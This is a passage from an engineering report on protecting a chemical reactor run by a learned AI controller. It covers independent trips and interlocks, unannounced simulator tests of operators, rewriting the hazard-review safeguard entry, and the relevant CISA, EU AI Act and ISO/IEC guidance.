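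A trip that stops the feed when the vessel falls below 75 °C would work much better. If the controller suddenly lowered the setpoint to 72 °C, the vessel would cool through 75 °C in under six minutes, and the feed would stop before much reagent had built up. If the controller lowered the setpoint over an hour, the trip would act after about 37 minutes. A separate limit of 110 kg/h on the feed would complete the protection. Both values match the alarm band around the base setpoints, but neither the controller nor the operator could override these limits.

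An interlock could also prevent the wrong correction. HSE distinguishes a trip, which acts when the plant leaves its safe limits, from an interlock, which blocks an action that could create a hazard. The reactor's interlock could block any increase in temperature while the reagent balance shows more than 25 kg of excess reagent, but it would be only as reliable as that balance.

The low-temperature trip also stops the feed during harmless cold spells, and operators would need an approved way to start up from cold. Alhazmi notes that process accidents are concentrated in startups and shutdowns, so a false trip adds risk as well as interrupting production. But a trip can provide far more risk reduction than an operator, including the SIL 2 protection that the example plant needs if a fifth of the controller's failures are in-range.

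### Unannounced faults on a simulator

If the site still wants credit for the operator, it has to test whether operators notice in-range failures. Card drills cannot test this, because operators learn of the fault from the card.

A better test is to introduce the fault unannounced during routine simulator sessions. The operator runs the simulated plant with the usual screens and distractions, and with a reagent alarm if the real plant has one. In some sessions, at a random time, the learned controller moves to unsafe setpoints while every reading stays in range. The operator passes by stopping the feed and holding the temperature before the vessel contains 100 kg of unreacted reagent.

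If the true PFD were 0.1, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

so 29 successes without a failure support a PFD of 0.1 at 95% confidence. If one operator fails, the site needs 46 tests in total, and with two failures it needs 61. The site should choose the number before it starts, since adding tests until the result looks good would weaken the evidence.

This is demanding even for good operators. A group with a true PFD of 0.05 has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 tests without a failure, and a group with a true PFD of 0.01 has a 75% chance.

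Most sessions should contain no fault, or operators will learn to expect one. If one session in ten has a fault, 29 faults require 290 sessions. With 20 operators and two-hour sessions, that is 29 hours per operator, which the site could spread over a couple of years. The trainers should also record how often operators stop the feed in fault-free sessions, because an operator who stops it at every small change would pass every test but be useless in the plant.

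The faults need to vary too, because operators talk to one another and after a few sessions everyone will know to look for 72 °C. Detection rates may also differ between controller faults, in which case 29 successes on a mixture of faults give little evidence about the fault that is hardest to detect. The simulator must include the unreacted reagent, or the cooling valve will not behave as it would in the plant.

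A site can try a milder version on the working plant. With management approval, an engineer could lower the temperature setpoint to 77 °C and see whether anyone asks why. At 100 kg/h the unreacted reagent would settle at about 67 kg, well below the dangerous amount. This would test whether operators notice a problem under real conditions, but not whether they can diagnose it or respond to it.

The tests may improve performance as well as measure it. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, practice with a fallible aid improved students' performance.

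### Rewriting the safeguard entry

The reactor's original worksheet row lists the deviation "temperature too high" and the safeguard "operator notices and stops the feed". An in-range failure needs its own row because the temperature is low and the safeguards are different. The deviation could be "more unreacted reagent", and the cause could be "learned controller lowers the temperature setpoint or raises the feed setpoint within its permitted range".

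The new safeguard entry could then read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | High-priority alarm when the reagent balance shows 25 kg above normal |
| Source | A separate feed meter and cooling-water instruments, on a computer that the learned controller cannot write to |
| Action | Board operator switches off the learned controller, stops the feed and holds the present temperature; does not return to 80 °C until a sample shows 50 kg or less |
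| Time | Alarm 26 minutes after a sudden change; 44 minutes then remain; operator completes the action within 20 |
| Evidence | Simulated fault tests of the alarm, unannounced operator tests, yearly practice and instrument checks |

The 20 minutes is less than half the time remaining, as Bridges recommends. An auditor can check every line of this entry but had nothing to examine in the original. The team still has to check whether it may credit the alarm alongside the other layers in the BPCS.

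Several changes to the controller should reopen the row:

- retraining, or any new version
- a different reward, or a different set of inputs
- wider limits on the setpoints, or a faster permitted rate of change
- control of an additional valve or setpoint
- for a language model, a new prompt or a different reasoning setting

Changes to the plant can also require a new review. A new catalyst can change k, a recalibrated feed meter can shift the reagent balance, and merging two operator consoles reduces the attention available for each unit. Restarting the same controller version on the same plant should not require a new review.

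To apply these rules, the site must know exactly which version is running. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. Alhazmi used one to freeze the general part of the language model's prompt and stored every decision so that others could replay the tests. A plant could do the same with its controller, then test each new version on the stored fault cases before putting it into service.

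### Guidance from nine government agencies

The most specific official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the document on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

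The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They advise companies to limit such control unless a human is in the loop, which is stricter than the practice at ENEOS Materials, where the learned controller moves the valves itself. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

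Much of the advice from CISA and its partners matches the checks described above. They want companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, compare AI outputs with other sensors, and add AI failures to their existing functional safety procedures, including how to bypass the AI. They want logs to identify the AI separately from human users, which would let an incoming operator see whether 72 °C came from the AI or a person. They also ask companies to learn how often a system gives false alarms compared with true ones.

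The guidance does not give a detection rate, a response time or a PFD, so a LOPA team cannot cite it to justify a credit. It does support reopening the hazard review when a site installs a learned controller.

### The EU's oversight rules and their timetable

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended to 27 July 2026). Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect anomalies, override them and stop them in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For the example reactor, a stop button that returned the vessel to 80 °C would arguably fail the safe-state requirement.

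It is less clear whether Article 14 applies to a learned controller in a chemical plant. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or if it has one of the uses listed in the Act. One listed use is critical infrastructure, but the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page mentions digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, not chemical plants. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes this route as narrow, with several conditions, all of which a system must meet.

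The definition of a safety component changed in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system intended solely for optimisation or automation does not perform a safety function. But the same law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The reactor's controller therefore seems to meet the definition even if a company bought it purely to increase production, because its failure could burst the vessel. To count as high-risk, it would still have to fall under one of the listed product laws or uses. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that the amendment excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI, so machinery is no longer a direct route.

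The amendment also postponed the obligations, which now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to product safety components from 2 August 2028. Most systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amended article does not specify whether retraining counts as such a change, which matters for any plant that updates its controller regularly.

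Technical standards are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Even where Article 14 applies, it may do little to improve detection. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues supports this concern, since a warning alone did not stop most students from overlooking the aid's first miss.

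### ISO and IEC work on functional safety

CISA and its partners observe that current international standards for AI mostly suit office and business computing rather than plants. ISO and IEC have begun to fill this gap with a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It covers, among other arrangements, equipment controlled by an AI system and kept safe by conventional, non-AI functions. The example reactor would work this way with a low-temperature trip. A site cannot claim compliance with the report, because technical reports contain no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification meant to add requirements, was still in preparation in 2025.
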